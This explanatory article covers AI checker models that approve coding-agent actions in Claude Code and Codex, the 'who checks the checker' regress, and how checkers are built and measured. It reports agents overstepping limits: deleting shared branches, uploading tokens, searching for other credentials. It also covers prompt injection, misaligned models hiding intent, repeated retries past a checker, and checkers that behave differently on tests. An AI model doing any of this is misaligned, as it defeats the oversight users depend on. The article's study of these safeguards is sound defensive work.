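# Using AI models to check the actions of AI agents, and the problem of who checks the checker

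## How AI agents act and why a model is asked to approve their actions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps. A language model by itself only produces text, so developers connect it to an ordinary program that scans its output for requests in a fixed format, such as to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another request, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. Each request is an action, and it can be checked before the program carries it out.

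Programmers were the first large group to work this way. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the figure at 59%. Two of the agents they use are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI. Since the spring of 2026 both have offered to put a second AI model at the point between request and execution. This second model, the checker, reads the proposed action and allows or blocks it. (Anthropic calls its checker a classifier and OpenAI calls its own a reviewer.)

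### One coding session

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal log of agent incidents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and branches usually exist both on the programmer's own machine and on a server that the team shares. The agent first listed the branches on the shared server, which changed nothing. It then wrote a text pattern to select branches for removal and issued a command to delete them from the server. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may only have wanted to tidy up their own machine.

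Reading the agent's code would not have helped this user, because the agent had not written any. Wu and colleagues point out more generally that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished program. Reviewing code is a separate job from approving actions, even when the same person does both.

The text of the command doesn't show whether it is dangerous, either. The same command would have been right if the user had named those branches and asked for them to be deleted from the server. So whoever approves the action has to compare it with the user's authorisation, which in this session was four ambiguous words.

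### Prompts, sandboxes and no checks

Before models could approve actions, users had three ways to run an agent. The most cautious was manual approval, in which the program pauses, shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). With manual approval, users can't start a large task and walk away from it.

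A sandbox is an isolated environment that sets fixed limits on which files and network addresses an action can reach, without judging the particular action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, permission settings control whether the agent asks first, while the sandbox limits what an action can touch once it runs. Inside a sandbox with no network access, the command to delete the team's branches would fail, but so would a command to send finished work to the same server. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

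Codex combined the sandbox with manual approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that its default mode let the agent read files, edit inside one chosen folder and run local commands there. The user had to approve anything beyond those limits, and much of it was mundane, such as a network call or a short script.

The remaining option was to turn the checks off. Claude Code has a setting for this named "dangerously skip permissions", which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated environments, and Codex has a Full Access mode. With the Claude Code setting on, rules that a user has written to forbid particular actions still apply, but the agent otherwise proceeds on its own.

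### Approval fatigue

Manual approval protects the user only if the user reads the prompts. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of them. In August it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An approval rate that high is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's model reviewer, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. That is a higher share than the human users of Claude Code approve, though the comparison is loose because the products and the mix of requests differ. Finding out whether people are paying attention requires a measure other than their approval rate.

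Claude Code sometimes presents a plan, an outline of the work ahead, and asks the user to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do push back when they are shown something they consider worth reading. But they might reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger, so this comparison is imperfect too.

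The settings data are less open to other explanations, because they record people removing the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command to run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed all shell commands and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so allowing Python in practice allows almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point either used the mode without checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

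OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave standing permission to launch another Codex session with its safeguards disabled.

Both companies had a replacement for manual prompts to promote when they published these numbers. Independent evidence is more limited but consistent with them. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, did this more often than those who did not, which suggests that understanding the risk is not enough to make people read the prompts.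 The answers are self-reported, the researchers do not claim that the sample is representative, and they discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions during quality screening.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants checked the agent's actions more or less closely depending on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. The researchers warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A "don't ask again" button can turn an approval given out of fatigue into a permanent rule. The researchers also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

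In an Anthropic experiment that tested attention directly, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users seem to be still supervising, but to have moved their attention from individual prompts to the general direction of the work. That is a sensible way to catch an agent that is building the wrong thing, but a poor way to catch a single irreversible command, which takes effect before anyone has time to interrupt.

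### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four causes, and the session with the branches can illustrate all of them:

- Overeager behaviour: the agent has the user's goal right but takes more initiative than the user would approve. It deletes the team's branches because a thorough clean-up seems to call for it.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far the action reaches. It treats a branch as its own when a colleague is still working on it.
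- Prompt injection: instructions hidden in content the agent reads turn it away from the user's task. Someone has planted a line in a project file that tells agents to delete the branches.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, and deleting the branches serves that goal. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice.

The company attributes several of its logged incidents to overeagerness. Agents deleted shared branches, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In another case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials instead of asking.

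A checker does not have to diagnose the cause of a bad action, since it should block the action whatever the cause. But the cause does affect how easy the action is to recognise. An overeager action contains no hostile reasoning and looks like competent problem-solving taken a step too far. An injected action will often look out of place given the user's request. A misaligned model could be the hardest to catch. Trębacz and colleagues note that a model hiding its intent might write a request that looks benign, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which their reviewer does not check. They say Auto-review is not a defence against such a model. Anthropic tuned its own checker mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because those were the cases it had examples of.

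### Counting a checker's mistakes

Evaluations of checkers use the same few rates. In an example with invented counts, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. Fixed rules send 1,000 of the actions to the checker and let the other 9,000 run.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checker blocked | 72 | 46 |
| Checker allowed | 8 | 874 |
| Never reached the checker | 20 | 8,980 |
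| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the checker blocks. The checker saw 80 and blocked 72, so its catch rate is 90%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, here 46 of 920, or 5%. Anthropic publishes the miss rate as the "false-negative rate" and the false-alarm rate as the "false-positive rate", while OpenAI publishes the catch rate as "recall". A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker that blocked everything would score 100% on both.

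Coverage is the share of relevant actions that reach the checker at all. If the relevant actions are the dangerous ones, coverage here is 80/100, or 80%. The person whose files are at stake cares about every dangerous action that runs, including those the checker never saw. There are 8 + 20 = 28 of them, which makes the end-to-end miss rate 28%, nearly three times the checker's own figure. The general formula is

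end-to-end miss rate = 1 − (coverage × catch rate) = 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.28.

Even with a flawless checker, the end-to-end miss rate would still be 20%. Getting below that would require changing the rules that decide which actions get checked.

OpenAI has published similar counts from real use, in an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. The snapshot is good evidence that the reviewer rarely interrupts the agent. It doesn't show the miss rate or the coverage of dangerous actions, because nobody counted how many of the 713 approved actions, or of the 9,280 unreviewed ones, were dangerous. The design relies on the sandbox to keep the unreviewed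 actions from doing serious harm.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces permission prompts with a checker, in the last week of March 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that it was a research preview limited to the Team plan and that an administrator had to approve its use. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in the second half of April. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and a model answers the requests that would otherwise wait for a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions using Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions under manual approval. By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured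 by the volume of text processed.

Anthropic began turning the checker on by default in August. It announced on 7 August that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. Enterprise customers and those using the models through Anthropic's programming interface or cloud providers still had to opt in. On 22 October the company said most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same three plans. By December a later edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, with no restriction by plan.

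Making auto mode the default extends it to people who carefully review each action, unless they notice the change and switch back. An opt-in feature mostly attracts people who find the prompts a burden. In March Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permissions entirely, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand. The August announcement justifies the switch by comparing auto mode with a typical user clicking through prompts, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

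For everyone else, a model now makes the decision. This raises the regress objection, which is that if a model's actions need checking by another model, the checker needs checking too, and so on without end.

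## The objection that the checker needs a checker

People usually put the regress objection as a question. Alan Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, lists an "infinite regress problem" among the risks of having AI systems audit each other: if one AI audits another, "who audits the auditor?" Shark, who teaches public policy at George Mason University, answers that humans must stay in the loop at some point, though he allows that a third level of AI might come first. A question is hard to assess, so it helps to write out the argument behind it:

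1. Nobody should rely on an AI model's output unless something reliable has checked it.
2. A checker's verdict is itself the output of an AI model.
3. So nobody should rely on the verdict unless something reliable has checked that too. If the something is another AI model, the same requirement applies to it.
4. A chain of checks has to stop somewhere, and a model can't count as its own check, either directly or through other models.
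5. Therefore a chain made up only of AI models never gives anyone grounds to rely on the agent's actions.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Shark's answer is to accept the conclusion and put a person at the end of the chain. But it is hard to see why premise 1 should apply only to models. If models need checking because they make mistakes, so do people, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. If the premise applied to everyone, it would rule out relying on any inspection, which suggests that the premise is flawed.

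The objection is ambiguous because "reliable" can mean that someone has good reason to accept the checker's verdict (justification), that the checker has no motive to overlook problems (incentives), or that the checker is seldom wrong (reliability). A reply that answers the objection in one sense can fail in another.

### Justification

As a point about justification, the objection is that a verdict gives a user a reason to let an action run only if the user has a reason to accept the verdict. *The Regress Problem* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) illustrates how each reason is only as good as the one behind it, with the example of someone who believes that there is a snake under the bed because a neighbour said that one had escaped. The neighbour got a text message from the police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house.

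Scholars often trace the problem to the ancient Greek sceptic Agrippa. His trilemma is that a chain of reasons must stop at a reason that no other reason supports, loop back on itself or go on forever. The sceptics thought none of these options could justify a belief. Other philosophers have defended each option, and each has a counterpart in the design of AI checks.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. Aristotle argued that proof has to start from something that is not itself proved. For an AI check, the usual candidate for a foundation is a person with the final say. A sceptic will object that any reason for trusting this person extends the chain, and that stopping there without a reason is arbitrary. A fact that takes little judgement to establish, such as the absence of a network connection in a sandbox, makes a better foundation. Somebody still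 has to confirm it, but that is much easier than confirming that a checker understood a vague request.

Coherentists hold that beliefs support each other, and that we justify a whole system of beliefs rather than individual ones. The counterpart here would be a checker whose verdicts fit with other models' verdicts, the activity logs and user complaints. Such agreement is evidence, provided the sources could have disagreed. Shark warns that two models trained on similar data may share blind spots and so agree even when both are wrong.

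Infinitists accept the endless chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the usual complaint against them. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, nobody is a bag short and the sugar has come from nowhere. The philosopher Ricki Bliss replies that each person's sugar is still explained by the next person, but that nothing explains why the chain contains any sugar at all. Similarly, a developer with a tall stack of checkers could explain why she accepted each verdict, because the level above approved it, but not why the stack as a whole deserved any confidence.

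Probabilities make the endless chain look better than this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each checker works properly with probability 95% if the checker above it works properly, and with probability 70% if it does not. Let *t* be the probability that the top checker works properly. Then the probability for the checker directly below it is

0.95*t* + 0.70(1 − *t*) = 0.70 + 0.25*t*.

Someone who knows nothing about *t* can only place this figure between 70% and 95%. One level further down it is 0.70 + 0.25(0.70 + 0.25*t*) = 0.875 + 0.0625*t*, which lies between 87.5% and 93.75%. At the third level the range is 91.9% to 93.4%, and with more levels it approaches 93.3% whatever *t* is. So in a long chain it hardly matters whether anyone can justify trusting the top checker. The confidence depends on the 95% and 70% rates, and somebody has to justify those instead. If a checker with a broken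 supervisor worked only 20% of the time, the same calculation would settle at 80%.

The ancient sceptics suspended judgement about what was true but went on acting by appearances and custom. In the case of the snake, that means taking the neighbour's word. Someone deciding whether to let an agent run is also choosing how to act, and can do so without first proving that the checker's verdicts are correct, as long as their grounds are good enough for what is at stake.

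### Incentives

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband posts over his wife. He doubted their motives rather than their ability to keep watch. Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, contrasts this with Plato's *Republic*, where a character calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If guards do need guards, a second set has to watch the first, a third has to watch the second, and so on, but as Hurwicz notes, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

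Hurwicz studied how to design rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Economists in this field look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no participant gains by changing only their own strategy. Hurwicz disagreed with those who had claimed that such an arrangement enforces itself, because they considered only the moves that the rules allow, and a guard can also break the rules by taking a bribe. He proposed considering every feasible move, legal or illegal, and calling enforcement successful when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. Whether every guard needs another guard then depends on what a guard gains by ignoring violations.

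He gives several examples of chains that end:

- A physical device needs no guard. Some parking lots have devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit. A sandbox plays this part for an AI agent.
- Some people have ethical standards that rule out corruption, along with enough power or respect to discipline the guards below them. Hurwicz calls them intervenors and thinks them rare but real.
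- Voters can throw out officials who tolerate corrupt police. The voters have a motive to do so, because they are the people the police are supposed to protect.
- Guards can watch each other in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3.
- Ambition can replace virtue. In one agency the staff took bribes and passed a share up through their supervisors. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

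The circle works only if watching a guard makes him honest, and it is uncertain whether this holds for three similar models. Hurwicz does not claim that self-interest always produces honest guards. His examples refute the claim that the regress never ends, but they don't show how to end it when only the guard knows whether he was watching.

David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) offers an arrangement for that case. The manuscript version (Rahman, 2010) opens with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to compare the till with the bills herself and hires Bob to do it every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without looking. A bonus for reporting that everything matches fails in the same way. With a flat wage, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count the money.

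Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is, so he has to count the money to be sure of his wage.

The same idea works when the monitor watches a person. In Rahman's main example Friday is a worker, Robinson is his monitor, and working or monitoring costs each of them effort worth $1. The contract runs as follows:

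1. The owner secretly tells Friday either to work or, once in a while, to shirk.
2. The owner asks Robinson to monitor, without revealing what he told Friday.
3. Robinson reports whether Friday worked.
4. The owner pays Robinson only if the report matches the secret instruction.

Suppose that the owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time. Rahman's formula then gives Robinson these payments:

| Secret instruction to Friday | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
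|---|---:|---:|
| Work (90% of the time) | $1.11 | $0 |
| Shirk (10% of the time) | $0 | $10 |

If Robinson monitors and tells the truth, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 on average. If he rests and always reports "worked", he earns 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 and saves effort worth $1, for a total of $2. Resting and always reporting "shirked" is also worth $2, so he has no reason to cheat. If the owner raises all the payments by 10%, monitoring is worth $2.20 and guessing is worth $2.10.

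The payment for a correct "shirked" has to be much larger because shirking is rare. If both correct reports paid the same, Robinson could collect 90% of the money by always saying "worked". The imbalance is more extreme when checking AI agents. In the earlier example, where 100 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a checker that approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

When the owner has told Friday to work, Friday is paid if Robinson monitored and reports that he worked. If Robinson monitors one time in ten, the owner must pay Friday $10 to make up for $1 of effort. Less monitoring requires larger payments, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits. The owner also loses Friday's output whenever Friday is told to shirk. Rahman suggests avoiding that loss by secretly asking Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

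Rahman ends the regress by arguing that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor's undetectable deviations". Some of the ways Robinson might depart from proper monitoring would change the pattern of his reports for at least some of the instructions to Friday. The owner can detect those departures and make them unprofitable. Others would leave the pattern the same whatever Friday does. The reports would then reveal Friday's shirking as well as before, so the owner can let Robinson behave that way. Robinson might have a further undetectable shortcut from there, but the same reasoning applies to it. Because he has only finitely many options, under Rahman's assumptions the process reaches some behaviour from which no undetectable departure is profitable.

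The contract fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner told him, since both can then rest and still be paid. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. He gives alternative payments that remove Friday's reason to share the secret truthfully, but they can't stop Robinson from buying it. He says the owner can write a contract that resists collusion if there is a second worker.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a checker that earns no wage. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, argues that the information an AI auditor is shown influences it much as money and careers influence people. The post draws a comparison with a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where environmental auditors reported less reliably when the firms they audited chose and paid them. In the blog's own test on 150 borderline cases, AI auditors sometimes dropped a correct objection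 after the audited system explained itself, even though it gave no new evidence. This is a single self-published experiment, but it shows that the party being checked can sway even a checker that earns no salary.

A developer that wants to keep its users also has an incentive to make its checker permissive. Users notice a false alarm at once because it interrupts their work, but they may not discover a miss for weeks, if ever. This incentive is a reason to want test results from someone who doesn't sell the product, though it isn't evidence that any developer has acted on it.

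Paying the checker for correct reports has no exact equivalent for a model. Developers could reward correct verdicts during training, but the resulting behavior might not carry over to new situations. Rahman's contract also includes a secret question to which the owner already knows the answer, and this part can be used with models without any theory of how they respond to incentives.

### Reliability

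Every check has an error rate, but premise 1 treats reliability as something a checker either has or lacks. In the example with 10,000 actions, an imperfect checker cut the number of dangerous actions that ran from 100 to 28, and nobody had to certify the checker as trustworthy first. If "reliable" means "seldom wrong", premise 1 is false, because an imperfect check that nothing else has checked can still make the agent's actions safer.

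Whether to add another checker then becomes a question of cost. Suppose the first check lets through 8 dangerous actions in every 10,000, and a second check would stop 4 of them. If each would cause $50 of damage, the second check saves $200 per 10,000 actions, which may be less than it costs to run. If each would cause $50,000 of damage, it saves $200,000. The right number of checks depends on how much damage a missed action could do, so a production database can reasonably have more of them than a hobby project.

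This only partly answers the objection. Some error always remains, a second check may make the same mistakes as the first, and somebody has to measure the rates used in the calculation. Shark also mentions over-trust, the temptation to rely on a system because another AI has certified it.

### The checker's narrower job

A common-sense reply is that the agent and the checker do different jobs, even if both are language models. The agent has to find a way to finish a task, while the checker only has to judge one action at a time. In the session with the old branches, deleting them was the agent's natural next step. A checker would only have to decide whether the user had authorised the deletion, and would have no task of its own to complete.

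Giving the checker a narrow job, with no task to finish, is a good answer to one part of the worry about incentives, because the pull towards finishing a task makes an agent overeager. It does less about the other parts. The auditors in the Strange Loop Canon test had no task to finish either, and some of them still gave way. A narrow job also wouldn't protect anyone from a checker model that had goals of its own.

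The reply also gives some reason to expect fewer errors, but the size of the benefit is unclear, and a narrow job can make some judgements harder. For example, a command that deletes a branch is easy to write, but judging it may require knowing whether a colleague is still working on that branch, and the material the checker reads may not include this. Even if a job is easier, that is not evidence that a particular model does it well.

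### Is it easier to judge a critique than to write one?

Another reply is that each checker can have its own checker, because the work should get easier at each level. For example, judging someone else's review of a long mathematical proof may be easier than reviewing the proof itself, because the reviewer has already picked out the steps that matter. If the pattern continues, a person at the top could supervise work they could never have checked directly.

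Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, participants answered a question directly. At the second, they read two people's answers and reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, the critique of a critique, they also read two such critiques before answering.

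Accuracy rose at every step on all five sets. But people higher in the chain also benefit from more accumulated work, since a critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques. The researchers therefore compared it with a majority vote among ordinary critiques, holding total effort roughly equal:

| Questions | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques, similar effort |
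|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Each set has 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 percentage points. On three of the five sets, the critique of critiques beat the vote by less than one question or not at all. The gain was clearest in mathematics. The researchers added a third level of critique for English reading and mathematics, and accuracy rose again, to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively. Participants at that level were also quicker and more confident than those answering directly. The results for people judging people therefore support the hypothesis, though the gain from the extra level is mostly small when effort is held equal.

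The results are less consistent when people judge AI output. Wen and colleagues chose harder mathematics and English questions, on which two versions of the language model Qwen2.5 outscored the participants. Working alone, people answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English questions correctly. After reading a model's answers and its critiques of them, they scored between 56% and 70% across the four combinations of subject and model. Going up one more level lowered their accuracy in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, accuracy rose at that level but had fallen at the one before, so none of the four shows the steady improvement that the hypothesis predicts.

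The experiments in which models judged models most resemble a chain of AI checkers, and they produced the weakest results. In most settings, the critiques struggled to beat the models' original answers. Higher levels of critique also rarely corrected mistakes that the lower levels agreed on. On questions that a model got right in some attempts but fewer than 70% of them, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6% of the time when both answers under review were wrong, and Qwen2.5 14B did so only 1.1% of the time. At the third level of critique, again with both inputs wrong, the figures were 2.7% and 1.3%.

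These are small models from before 2025, and current ones may do much better. The task also differs from approving actions, since the participants compared two rival answers to a question with a fixed solution, while a checker usually has one proposed action and a user's loosely worded request. Even if the hypothesis held in full, it would give a reason to expect less error at higher levels, which answers only the reliability version of the objection. Someone would still need grounds for accepting the top verdict, and a critic with a motive to ignore problems could do so at any level, however easy its job.

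### Measuring the checker instead of trusting it

The remaining reply is that a checker only needs to be measured. Ann can score Bob's reports without counting the till, because she took the money herself. In the same way, someone who writes dangerous commands on purpose already knows the correct verdict on each one, and can measure how often a checker gives it without consulting a better checker. Each verdict is compared with a known answer, so it doesn't have to go to a higher judge as the argument requires.

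Measurement is the most direct answer to the reliability version of the objection, because it supplies the rates that the calculation needs. It also gives a limited answer to the justification version, because testers can know what they planted without knowing in general how to tell good verdicts from bad ones.

Measurements of a checker are less reliable when they use actions that nobody planted. Someone has to judge which of the agent's real actions were dangerous, and careful people could disagree about whether "clean up old branches" covered the shared server. Relying on this judge is a milder form of the original problem, because the judge can take time over a sample of cases and ask the user what they meant, and a mistaken label distorts the measured rate without letting a dangerous action through. A rate measured on one set of actions also may not hold for a new agent or a different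 kind of work.

Measurement helps least with incentive problems. If Friday tips off Robinson, Robinson's reports will match the owner's instructions perfectly, and the owner will learn nothing from them about ordinary days. A checker that could recognise test cases and treated them differently would also earn an excellent score while offering little protection. Keeping the tests secret makes this less likely, but a good score cannot rule it out.

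## Deciding which actions are checked and what the checker is shown

Developers of a checker must decide which actions it judges and how much of the session it reads first. Both choices limit what it can catch, however good the model is. Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have chosen differently.

### Which actions reach the checker in Claude Code

Running a model on every action would be slow and expensive, so Claude Code applies fixed rules first. In March 2026 Anthropic described three tiers:

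1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run without a check. So do actions that match an "always allow" rule in the user's settings.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Programmers usually keep a project under version control, which records changes, so the user can review an edit afterwards.
3. Everything else goes to the checker, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder.

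If users' own broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, stayed in force, the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the checker. While auto mode is on, Claude Code therefore suspends rules that permit arbitrary code. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

Narrower rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that one of them can still let a destructive command run unchecked. The session in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" could go wrong this way. In Git, the version-control program involved, the command that deletes a branch from a shared server is a variant of the one that uploads work to it. A user tired of approving uploads might have allowed every command that begins that way, and the deletion would then run without a model checking it. The `classifyAllShell` setting prevents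 this by suspending all of the user's allow rules for shell commands, but it delays commands that would otherwise have run at once.

Without such a rule, the fixed rules decide whether each of the agent's two commands is checked. Listing the branches changes nothing, so that command runs unchecked if Claude Code recognises it as read-only. The deletion is neither read-only nor an edit to a project file, so it goes to the checker.

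By September, Anthropic had listed some protected files that don't get these shortcuts, including the project's version-control data and the agent's own settings. Claude Code sends changes to these files to the checker even if the user has a rule allowing them. An agent that could freely edit its settings might loosen its own restrictions.

### A fast verdict, then a reasoned one

The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it sees no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Since only that instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

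Using two stages can save a lot of compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast verdict takes 1 unit of compute, a reasoned verdict takes 10, and the first stage flags one action in ten for a reasoned verdict. The average is then 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 units per action, a fifth of what reasoning about every action would take.

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage let through. The first stage therefore has to be overcautious. The reasoning stage also adds some misses when it wrongly clears a dangerous action. Anthropic's measurements show both the drop in false alarms and the added misses.

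### Rules, exceptions and authorisation

The checker is instructed to judge what an action would do rather than how the command looks. If the agent joins several commands, the checker treats them as one action. If the agent writes a script that assembles a command, the checker has to work out what that command will be before allowing the script to run.

It then compares the action with a list of block rules. In March Anthropic had more than twenty by default, in four groups:

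- Destroying or leaking data, such as overwriting a project's history or sending internal data outside the company.
- Weakening security, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Trusting something without a basis, such as running code from an outside project or searching for usable passwords.
- Skipping review or affecting other people, such as changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.

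Deleting the team's branches fits both the first group and the last. The checker next looks for an exception. The few default exceptions included installing software that the project already lists as a requirement and uploading work to the branch in use. Neither covers deleting other branches.

The checker must still decide whether the user authorised the action, and it isn't enough that the action would serve the user's goal. The checker treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic says that auto mode would block an agent from deleting branches on the server if the user had only asked it to "clean up old branches", because the user didn't name any branches or mention the server.

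Authorisation is also where the checker most often goes wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), which doesn't mention overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Adding more block rules wouldn't fix such a mistake, since the checker had already identified the danger.

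By October Anthropic had divided the block rules into soft and hard ones. An exception can override a soft rule, and so can a user who describes the action directly and specifically. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. So the user in the branch session could probably get the deletion allowed by naming the branches and the server in the next message. Nothing said in the conversation overrides a hard rule. The built-in hard rule covers sending data outside, and Anthropic says a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

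Users can also forbid actions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the checker blocks uploads that it would normally allow, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that some condition has been met. But the checker finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which takes effect before the checker sees the action.

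The default rules have grown since March. Anthropic's September documentation lists more than forty kinds of blocked action, including disabling a security test and deleting an existing database or similar resource that the user didn't name. But one default has become more permissive. In March the rules blocked uploading work directly to the project's main branch, because this could skip review by colleagues. The checker now normally allows it and examines the content of the upload instead. A team that relied on the old behaviour has to add its own rule to be prompted again.

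### What happens after a denial

When the checker blocks an action, the agent keeps running. Claude Code tells it to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. In the branch session, the agent might show the user the old branches and ask which ones to delete. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, so it doesn't ruin a long task.

Retries also give the agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the checker. If the checker misses 10% of dangerous actions and each verdict is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. With 20 attempts, it is about 88%. Real attempts resemble each other, so the verdicts wouldn't be independent, and a well-behaved agent would stop trying. But the calculation shows why a checker that returns control to the agent needs a limit on denials.

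Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the session total. These limits haven't changed since March, but Claude Code originally ended an unattended run when it reached either one. According to the September documentation, the agent now carries on working, although the blocked action still doesn't run. Each further attempt still has to pass the checker, but repeated denials no longer end the run.

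OpenAI's Codex interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Both counts apply to a single turn, which is the work the agent does in response to one user message.

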